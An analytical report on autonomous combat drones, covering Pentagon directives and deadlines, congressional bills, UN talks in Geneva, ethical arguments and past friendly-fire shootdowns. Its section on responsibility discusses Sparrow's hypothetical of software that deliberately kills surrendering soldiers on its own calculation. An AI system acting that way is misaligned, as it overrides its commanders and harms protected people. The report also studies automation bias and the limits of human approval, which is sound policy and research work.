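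According to an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon wants to nominate a commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and have the headquarters working at a basic level by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs legislation, so officials are to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress doesn't act, the memo says, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

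October 2027 is therefore the date for a headquarters. The memo gives no date for letting drones attack by themselves, and it orders the services to set up careers for people who work with robots. The command could still bring later dates forward. The Air Force's earlier drones often lost funding to other priorities when budgets were tight, and a four-star commander with money to spend could protect new ones. That would help most with buying aircraft and training units, less with certification, and perhaps not at all with permission for drones to attack by themselves.

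### Four conditions for 2035

For an ordinary squadron's jets to routinely attack targets without a person approving each shot by the end of 2035, at least four things have to happen first. The technology has to work, officials have to certify it as safe and reliable, leaders have to permit it, and the air force has to field enough jets and trained units to use it. A fairly confident forecaster might give each of these a 70% chance of happening by 2035, though that figure is invented for illustration.

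If the four are independent, the chance that all of them happen is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

or 24%. A forecaster can consider every step likely and still expect the event not to happen. If the four always succeed or fail together, the chance is 70%.

The truth is probably in between, because some causes affect several conditions at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an arms race with China, and each condition is 90% likely if it happens and 50% likely if it doesn't. Each condition is still 70% likely overall, but the chance of all four is now 36%.

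| Assumption | Chance of all four by 2035 |
|---|---|
| Each is 70% likely, and they are independent | 24% |
| Each is 70% likely overall, and an arms race affects them all | 36% |
| Each is 70% likely, and they always happen together | 70% |
| Technology is 95% likely, the others 70%, all independent | 33% |
| Permission is 20% likely, the others 70%, all independent | 7% |

In the fourth row, near-certainty about the technology raises the chance only from 24% to 33%, assuming certification and permission become no more likely. Rapid progress in AI could make them more likely, since leaders may trust software with a long record of success. But if a frightening demonstration persuades governments to ban the weapons, the chance could fall below 24%.

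As the last row shows, two people who agree about the software can still forecast very different dates if they disagree about how likely leaders are to allow autonomous attacks. That judgment affects the date more than any flight test result. Meeting the American goals for 2032 would make the fielding condition more likely, but it would not settle the other conditions.

### What each date measures

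A useful forecast has to name an event that somebody could check. "Autonomous fighters by 2032" is too vague because it could come true in several ways. A better question is whether, before a given date, an air force will confirm that an uncrewed jet fired at a crewed enemy aircraft that no person had selected or approved as a target. Such an attack could still go uncounted, because the air force might keep it secret.

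The table sorts the dates above by level. Most of those for the sortie are about routine use of aircraft that people still direct.

| Level | Published date | What the date measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sortie | 2027 | Uncrewed jets begin to fly in British airspace |
| Sortie | Before 2030 | The RAF has its first operational CCAs, if Smyth gets his way |
| Sortie | 2029 | The U.S. Air Force has its first 100 Massed Modular Aircraft |
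| Sortie | 2032 | The U.S. Air Force has 500 of them and at least 500 CCAs |
| Sortie | 2035 | The RAF's Tempest enters service, perhaps as its last new crewed fighter |
| Sortie | 2050 | Autonomous vehicles are normal, with people still overseeing them |
| Sortie, weapon release | No date in these forecasts | Software may attack without a person's approval |
| Squadron | October 2027 | The Autonomous Warfare Command starts work, with people in charge |
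| Squadron | 2050 | Software does much more of the planning and direction of battles |
| Squadron, all decisions | No date in these forecasts | Software chooses missions and risks without human direction |
| Maintenance | No date in these forecasts | Machines keep combat jets flying without mechanics |

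## What do the rules allow, and where could a hard limit go?

The Pentagon could already approve a CCA that chooses and attacks its own targets. The Air Force has promised that people will decide every shot, but that promise covers only the CCA programme, and no wider American rule requires a person to make that decision. A *hard limit* would be a binding rule that reserves a decision to humans however capable the software becomes. Some members of Congress and a majority of governments at the UN talks on autonomous weapons want binding rules of some kind, but several of their proposals would still let a CCA fire without a person approving the shot.

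### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. A weapon that can select its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, identify and rank possible targets, and time the shot.

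A particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific target group, but "enemy fighters" is not, because it is a general class. So it matters a great deal what pilots may enter as a CCA's "pilot-defined parameters". The table applies the definitions to some orders a pilot might give.

| Order to the CCA | Category | Senior review of the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Attack this aircraft | Semi-autonomous | None |
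| Attack these four fighters, in whatever order works best | Semi-autonomous | None |
| Attack any enemy fighter in this block of airspace | Autonomous | Twice |
| Shoot down missiles aimed at you while I watch | Autonomous but supervised | None, because of an exemption |
| Fly ahead unarmed as a decoy | Outside the directive | None |

Designers of both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". A commander who studies an area and then sends a weapon to attack any enemy radar there for two hours has exercised some judgement. The officials who review the weapon decide whether that is enough.

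None of this requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase never appeared in the 2012 version of the directive. The Pentagon did not add it in 2023. Yet in May 2026 a Pentagon official told CNN that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is wrong about the directive, though it may be roughly true of how American forces have used their weapons, with the Phalanx gun as an exception.

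An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials before full development and again before forces receive it. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. They check that the weapon will operate only within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or request instructions if it can't. They also want a legal review and plans for realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Before fielding, they want a demonstration that engineers can quickly reprogram the software if it behaves in unintended ways.

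A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. Officials therefore have to judge whether retraining a classifier changes the weapon enough to require a new review. Commanders also need approval before they use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one. An air force might need no new hardware to let its pilots enter "enemy fighters" as the target instead of a single track, but it would still need approval.

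Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. The exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations. The second exemption could matter most for CCAs. It applies to "materiel targets", meaning equipment, which includes an incoming missile. It is less clear whether the term also covers the crewed fighter that launched the missile. If it does, a CCA supervised by an operator could select and attack a crewed fighter in self-defence without the weapon ever having had a senior review.

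The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, a condition that could apply during most of a war. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit its waivers and noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

The 2023 version no longer includes a rule, cited by Endsley in 2015, that barred semi-autonomous weapons from attacking new targets after losing their communications link. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect. However, an approved autonomous weapon could continue choosing targets while an enemy jammed its link, provided it stayed within its time and area limits.

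### The order to rewrite it

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to the rules. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had no fixed revision schedule before. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with the software, but they also give officials a chance each year to loosen them.

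The memorandum neither requires human approval of attacks nor rules it out. It calls for AI that is "steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition. The memorandum also says earlier administrations slowed military AI with "undue bureaucracy", which suggests the new directive will be looser than the old one.

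Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June that the update would increase the risk to civilians, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). No text of the update was public at the time. Whatever the new version contains, the executive branch can revise, reinterpret or waive a directive without asking Congress, as one critic quoted in the same article pointed out.

The Pentagon has also reportedly revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance that staffs use to choose what to attack, but these reports are harder to assess. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), published on 26 June by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, attributes the story to unnamed Western media that cited an internal document. By this account, a person initiates each action under the present rules, but the doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control,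 which would be a change from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. Sputnik also quotes a spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said the revision drew on years of study. The quotation supports the claim that the doctrine was revised, but not Sputnik's second-hand account of what the revision permits.

### What Congress has proposed

A law would be harder to loosen than a directive. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would write the senior review and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets.

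The committee also wants a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be one of its most useful ideas, because test ranges can stage only a few dozen of the rare cases in which software might shoot at the wrong aircraft. But people have to study the reports and judge the tests, and the draft assigns the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

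The senators' draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the draft doesn't explain what human judgement would look like. The draft is much firmer about nuclear weapons and would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also proposed banning AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee left that out.

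The House committee's version generally defers more to the Pentagon, but it would cover more of a squadron's work. It would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, because lawmakers are concerned about AI that generates target lists and operational plans, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The directive probably doesn't now cover a program that draws up the night's targets but leaves weapon release to people, because the program is not itself a weapon system.

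Liang wrote in the summer that Congress might not pass the Senate committee's rules. The House and Senate must pass the same text, and negotiators can drop or soften any part of it before they do. None of the rules binds the Pentagon until the bill becomes law.

In July, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, which looks stricter. It covers any use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled system. The Pentagon would have to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use. It would also have to ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal purpose.

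The "or" in that phrase weakens the rule a lot, because if oversight alone is enough, a CCA could select and shoot at a crewed fighter while a person watched. Attacks on uncrewed aircraft might not count as intentionally lethal.

Another part of Beyer's bill could restrict a CCA more by requiring an operator, for the first five years, to verify every target with a second source or with data that did not come exclusively from AI. A second source helps most when its errors are independent of the first one's, but the bill does not require that independence. The rule could also be hard to follow in a fight beyond visual range, where a pilot may have nothing to check except what software displays.

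Beyer exempts missile defence and other systems designed to intercept missiles, munitions "or other weapons" used against the United States or its forces. The exemption exists because nobody has time to check a second source on a missile that will arrive in 20 seconds. But an attack drone is arguably a weapon too, and a government lawyer might argue that an armed enemy jet is one. The Pentagon would then try to claim the exemption for a CCA that guards a base, although Congress could prevent that by listing the kinds of incoming weapon the exemption covers.

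The bill would also require the Pentagon to report within a year on how much these rules had prevented or delayed the use of force. Critics of human approval say it takes too much time, and supporters say the delay is acceptable. Neither side has published figures from real operations, so even a routine report would be valuable.

### Limits set by a supplier

A company that sells AI to the armed forces can try to limit its use by contract. In January 2026 Hegseth required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang reports that the Pentagon responded in February and March with "unprecedented coercive actions". It designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith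 Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal appeals court upheld that designation in September, although a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation.

The June memorandum makes such limits harder to keep. It requires the Pentagon to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

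Even if a company's limit survived, it would apply only to that company's product. The CCA programme gets its mission software from other firms, such as Shield AI and Collins Aerospace. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) also argue that AI companies' red lines set "a remarkably low bar" because they concentrate on extreme cases. For example, a ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover a model that proposes a hundred targets to an officer who has an hour to approve them.

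### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states and five protocols on particular weapons. Members decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Their review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will instead work on an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

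The proposal was much stronger at the start of the week, when a majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates weakened it to win over both countries. At two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed the reference to prohibitions. Løvold plainly wants a treaty, but Jurist, whose account is more neutral, reports the same result.

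Russia argued that existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states as supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward".

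China has proposed a ban that sounds strict but would restrict little. Its 2022 working paper for these talks proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as, among other things, impossible to stop once started. A CCA that a person could call back would not fit that description, even if it chose every target itself.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants one ban on weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and another on weapons that deliberately target people, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Before the conference, the ICRC had argued that the experts' existing draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. The experts will now spend two more years on the text.

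A binding protocol from these talks before 2029 therefore looks unlikely. It would take effect only after 20 states accepted it and would bind only the states that did. Russia and the United States could stay out even if they let the others go ahead. Løvold thinks governments that want binding rules will have to negotiate them somewhere else, where no single country has a veto. That would be quicker, but the countries with the most advanced combat drones might not join.

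American allies have their own standards, and the wording varies. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO. Like the American phrase, these leave much to whoever decides what is appropriate. If British and American CCAs fly in one formation, their commanders will need to agree on a more exact standard.

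### What Washington and Beijing said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in the same month as the Geneva conference. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

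Even if both governments meant what they said, neither phrase specifies who has to approve a missile shot. A commander who orders jets to attack any enemy aircraft in an area is "involved" in the decision, and arguably controls it. The statements would start to matter for a CCA if the two countries agreed on which decisions a person has to make and how soon before the shot.

### Five limits on one mission

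Suppose four CCAs are guarding a tanker when the enemy jams their link to the controller. If the rules allow it, the controller has already given half an hour's approval to attack any enemy aircraft in a 50-by-50-kilometre square of airspace, but has not approved any individual target. The table shows what each possible limit would let software do next.

| Limit | Attack an enemy drone in the square | Attack a crewed enemy fighter in the square | Attack a missile battery and its crew outside the square | Order four more jets into the fight |
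|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every shot | No | No | No | Yes |
| A person approves the target class, area and time | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No attacks on people | Yes | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Yes |
| A human commander for each squadron | Yes | Yes | Only if the commander's orders allow it | No |
| Human control of nuclear weapons only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

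Requiring approval for every shot is the strictest of these rules and the easiest to explain. If the link is jammed, the jets can evade, flee or put themselves between the enemy and the tanker, but they cannot fire at any target the controller has not already approved. The rule would need to state how long an approval lasts, because a fighter approved as a target ten minutes before the jamming may since have turned for home or lowered its landing gear to surrender. Lawmakers would probably also exempt defence against incoming missiles, as Beyer does.

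Approving a class, an area and a time lets the jets go on fighting without a link. How much protection it gives depends on the numbers. The expected number of harmless aircraft that wander into the approved airspace is roughly

*n* = *r* × *A* × *t*

where *r* is how often they turn up per square kilometre per hour, *A* is the area and *t* is the time. Say there is one for every million square kilometres per hour. The controller's square covers 2,500 square kilometres for half an hour, so the chance that a harmless aircraft enters it is about 1 in 800. If a general approved a square 500 kilometres on each side for a whole day, the jets could expect to meet six. A law that required approval of an area and a time but set no maximum for either would permit both orders.

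A ban on attacking people would do little in air combat if it covered only weapons that search for human beings as such, because a CCA searches for aircraft. On a wider reading, the ban would also protect the pilot of an enemy fighter and the crew of a missile battery, so software could choose only uncrewed targets. The CCA would then have to determine whether anyone was aboard an aircraft, which radar cannot show directly. Some fighters, such as the Tempest, may fly with or without a pilot, so even correctly identifying the aircraft might not reveal whether it was crewed. As air forces buy more drones, a growing share of air combat would also fall outside the ban.

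Requiring a human commander for each squadron would stop software from sending in four more jets by itself, which none of the other limits would do. But the commander could order the squadron to destroy everything hostile it found that week and leave the rest to software. The rule would be stronger if it listed the decisions a commander may not delegate, such as accepting a mission, choosing how many jets to risk and calling off an attack.

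Requiring human control of nuclear weapons has the broadest support. The Senate committee included that requirement in its draft, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The requirement would not affect this mission, because the CCAs carry only conventional missiles.

These limits can also be combined. A government could require approval of every attack on a crewed aircraft, allow class approval for drones, and put a human commander over both. Stricter approval for crewed aircraft makes sense because mistakes about airliners are far worse than mistakes about drones, but the software would have to tell crewed aircraft from drones. Any such rule might still fail to prevent wrongful killing, and a government might abandon it in a war.

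Few proposals would limit autonomous flight or maintenance. The Pentagon's directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, such as a jet that flies a whole reconnaissance mission by itself or an uncrewed tanker that refuels fighters. Beyer's bill applies to the use of force, and the ICRC's proposed bans apply to weapons. Even if a person had to approve every shot, software could launch a CCA, choose its route and bring it home, and robots could repair and rearm it for the next flight. Airworthiness and air traffic regulators might still require a human supervisor or a mechanic's signature, but they could drop those requirements once the safety record was good enough.

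## Would a hard limit prevent wrongful killing?

A rule that a person must approve every shot would prevent some wrongful killings, but probably fewer than its supporters hope. People were in charge of the weapons when an American warship shot down an airliner with 290 people aboard in 1988, and when American Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft in 2003. The case for a hard limit therefore rests partly on the law of war, responsibility and human dignity.

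### What the law asks of an attacker

The law of war gives attackers three main duties, which a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions sets out in detail. (The United States never ratified that treaty but accepts the basic duties as binding.) Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians. They may shoot at a fighter, for example, but not at an airliner. Nor may they shoot at a pilot who has bailed out. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. They must also take precautions, such as checking the target as thoroughly as is feasible and cancelling the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

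Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that fully autonomous weapons could not meet these duties. It said that telling a fighter from a frightened civilian often requires understanding a person's intentions, and that weighing civilian deaths against military gain takes human judgement. If software predicts that destroying a missile battery will kill two civilians, whether that is excessive depends on what the battery threatens that night and on how many civilian lives a safer bombing raid is worth, which no sensor can measure.

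The best reply is that people can make this judgement in advance. A commander who lets jets attack enemy fighters over a closed stretch of sea for half an hour has already considered the risk to civilians, which may be close to zero. The law also requires only reasonable care. If software distinguished airliners from fighters better than pilots do, the duty to take precautions would be a reason to use it.

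This reply works less well for the duty to cancel an attack, because once the jets have lost their link, the software has to detect by itself that the attack has become unlawful.

The ICRC says that these duties belong to people, who cannot hand them to a machine. It worries mainly that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose, or even know, exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. In 2021 the ICRC proposed, besides its two bans, that other autonomous weapons be used only against targets that are military by nature, and away from civilians. It would also limit how long, how widely and how often they attack, and require that a person be able to step in, but not that a person approve every shot. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to guarantee "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and rejects weapons that choose their targets without it.

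### Who answers for the dead?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow makes the best-known argument about responsibility. He imagines an aircraft whose software deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The software has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, but it is hard to say who should stand trial here. The programmers could not predict what the software would decide, the commander did not order the attack, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

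Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he writes, we treat our enemies "like vermin". He objects to blaming the commander because officers would then answer for "actions over which they had no control". Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this passage the classic statement of the argument.

One reply is that commanders control whether to use the weapon. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already offers a way to divide responsibility. An officer who releases a weapon without a good idea of what it will do has done something wrong before it kills anyone. A senior officer could also agree beforehand to answer for whatever the weapon does.

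The philosopher Michael Robillard goes further in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017), a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre that ends by saying there are "no killer robots, just us". Robillard argues that a machine is responsible for its decisions if it really makes them itself, and that otherwise the people behind it are responsible.

Sparrow's argument is strongest against machines that form their own goals, and he accepts that weapons which only steer themselves raise no new problem. A CCA ordered to attack enemy fighters in one block of airspace is closer to a weapon that steers itself. If it shot down an airliner, investigators could ask who drew the block, who tested the software and who declared the airspace closed. The greater danger is that blame would be spread too thinly among these people for anyone to carry much of it. Human Rights Watch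 adds that criminal law holds commanders liable for crimes their subordinates commit, but a machine can't commit a crime.

### Death by algorithm

Some people would object to software that chose whom to kill even if it never made a mistake. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called for countries to halt work on weapons with such software until they had agreed on rules. He argued that machines, which have no morality and cannot die, should not have power over human life and death. He later called "death by algorithm" an insult to human dignity, because it reduces a person to data and leaves that person no one to ask for mercy.

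The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that killing someone lawfully requires a human being to consider whether there is good reason to do it, so people have a duty not to delegate the decision. He compared this to a trial, which needs people to weigh the evidence and the reasons on each side. A machine that printed correct verdicts would not replace them.

The dignity argument also seems to condemn many weapons that armed forces already use. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, calls the moral difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. An artillery crew may never see the people it kills. A fighter pilot who approves a missile shot from 80 kilometres away has considered a symbol on a screen and knows nothing about the person in the other cockpit.

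This comparison doesn't refute Heyns and Asaro, who could accept it and object to some of those weapons too. But it makes their argument less persuasive in air combat than on the ground, where a soldier might see an enemy's face and decide not to shoot. Their argument also gives no reason to stop software from shooting down a drone with no one aboard.

A stronger reply is that if software made fewer mistakes than people, requiring a human decision would lead to more innocent deaths. Passengers on a misidentified airliner would probably care more about whether the missile was fired than about who considered their dignity.

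### Would machines obey the law better?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that machines could obey the law of war better than people do, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can hold fire until its target is clearly identified, and it has no urge to avenge a dead friend. Arkin cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq in which about one in ten said they had mistreated civilians.

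Arkin's proposed safeguard is an "ethical governor", a program that compares each planned attack with coded rules and blocks it if any rule forbids it. This would help prevent a robot from bombing a hospital it had correctly identified, but it would not help much against misidentification. If the software has labelled an airliner a fighter, a rule against shooting at airliners will not block the attack. As the earlier base-rate example showed, even an accurate classifier can make this mistake often when enemies are rare.

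The point about fear is stronger. An uncrewed jet could wait for an unknown aircraft to shoot first, which few people would ask of a pilot. But the air force would have to accept the losses and program the jet to wait. It might do so for a jet patrolling alone, but not for one guarding a crewed tanker.

In response to Arkin, Human Rights Watch argues that people also bring compassion to war and can refuse orders to fire on civilians. Software that always obeys would carry out criminal orders too, so using it removes that protection. Arkin's claim is about what software could do one day. No air force has published a comparison of pilots and software on the same difficult identifications, so nobody outside the air forces can say which would kill fewer people by mistake.

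### Three shootings with people in charge

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with fighters. The ship's Aegis combat system accurately tracked the aircraft as it climbed. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), a sailor picked up a military identification code once, possibly from another aircraft on the ground, and labelled Flight 655 an F-14 fighter. Another sailor then reported several times that it was descending, though the screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain had a display directly in front of them but passed on these reports without checking it.

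The captain, Will Rogers, had learned of the possible threat about four minutes before firing, but had less than a minute to make the final decision. He had already turned down a request to fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was not emitting a fighter's radar signals. The information he received while he waited was worse than what he had before. The missiles killed all 290 people aboard.

Two doctors who assisted the inquiry suggested that the sailor's mistake was "scenario fulfilment", in which someone under stress expects an attack and rejects information that doesn't fit. Arkin has used the case to argue that machines would avoid this weakness. But the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes another error that had nothing to do with fear. Rogers asked about the aircraft by its track number, but the computer had since given that number to an American jet that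 really was descending, so he received a correct answer about the wrong aircraft.

The first Patriot shooting took place over Kuwait in March 2003 and killed both crew members of a British Tornado. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the jet's crew no warning. The Patriot crew lacked some of its communications gear and so had no wider picture of the airspace.

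That crew had about a minute to decide and followed the rules of engagement. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

An attempt to restore human control contributed to the second shooting, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, writes that commanders put the launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss because they wanted a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then created a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired. With no ballistic missile to intercept, the Patriot missile hit a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

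A rule requiring human approval would have prevented at most one of these three shootings. Rogers and the Tornado's attackers chose to fire, so only the F-18 was shot down without anyone knowingly approving an attack. Even that shot might have been legal under many proposed limits, because they exempt missile defence and the software had labelled the F-18 a missile. A similar mistake happened in December 2024, when a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet mistaken for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Lawmakers who exempt missile defence should ask for some check that the target is a missile.

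Having a person in charge didn't settle who was responsible, either. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the Vincennes inquiry faulted the crew rather than Aegis. Yet the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff found no culpable conduct aboard, and the defence secretary withdrew the one letter of censure. After the F-18 was lost, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair. Even without autonomous weapons, people can escape blame for decisions they made or be blamed for decisions they hardly controlled.

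### What experiments show about approval

We can't tell from these accidents how often people accept bad advice from a machine, because nobody investigates the times they reject it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation that was right or wrong at random, and they could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the experimenters described the source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

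After advice from an AI, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some knowledge and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The results fit that explanation, but the percentages include good changes as well as bad ones. Participants had got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible.

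A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured mistakes more directly. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the first experiment. When the AI was wrong and participants could have checked it, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following it, compared with 18% for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians changed theirs about equally often for both.

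This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training was the cause. Cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52%. The analysis adjusts for both differences, but not for everything else that distinguishes people who choose West Point. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians.

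The paper's other main finding, that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, is less reliable. The paper counts about nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice as rejections, so the count must include many people who had agreed with the AI from the start.

Neither experiment put anyone under fire. In both, the advice was wrong about half the time, which gave people good reason to stay alert. Real software would be wrong far less often. Kahn and her colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate. Better software may therefore make its supervisors worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

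The number of wrongful attacks that get past human approval is

*N* × *w* × (1 − *c*)

where *N* is the number of attacks that software proposes, *w* is the share that are wrong, and *c* is the share of wrong ones that people catch. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 proposed attacks.

| Software and crew | Wrong proposals | Stopped by the crew | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor software, alert crew | 100 | 60 | 40 |
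| Poor software, trusting crew | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Good software, alert crew | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Good software, trusting crew | 10 | 1 | 9 |

If an air force improves its software and its crews become less vigilant, wrongful attacks fall from 40 to 9. But human approval then prevents only one wrongful attack, down from 60.

Some researchers would respond by using people only where they help most. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people made less effort when an AI was confident. The best arrangement let the AI decide those cases and sent the uncertain ones to people. Copying this for weapons would be risky, because an enemy can deceive the software into making confident mistakes.

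### When approval is more than a formality

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that training, design and procedures can reduce people's tendency to defer to machines. The three shootings suggest what those measures would have to achieve.

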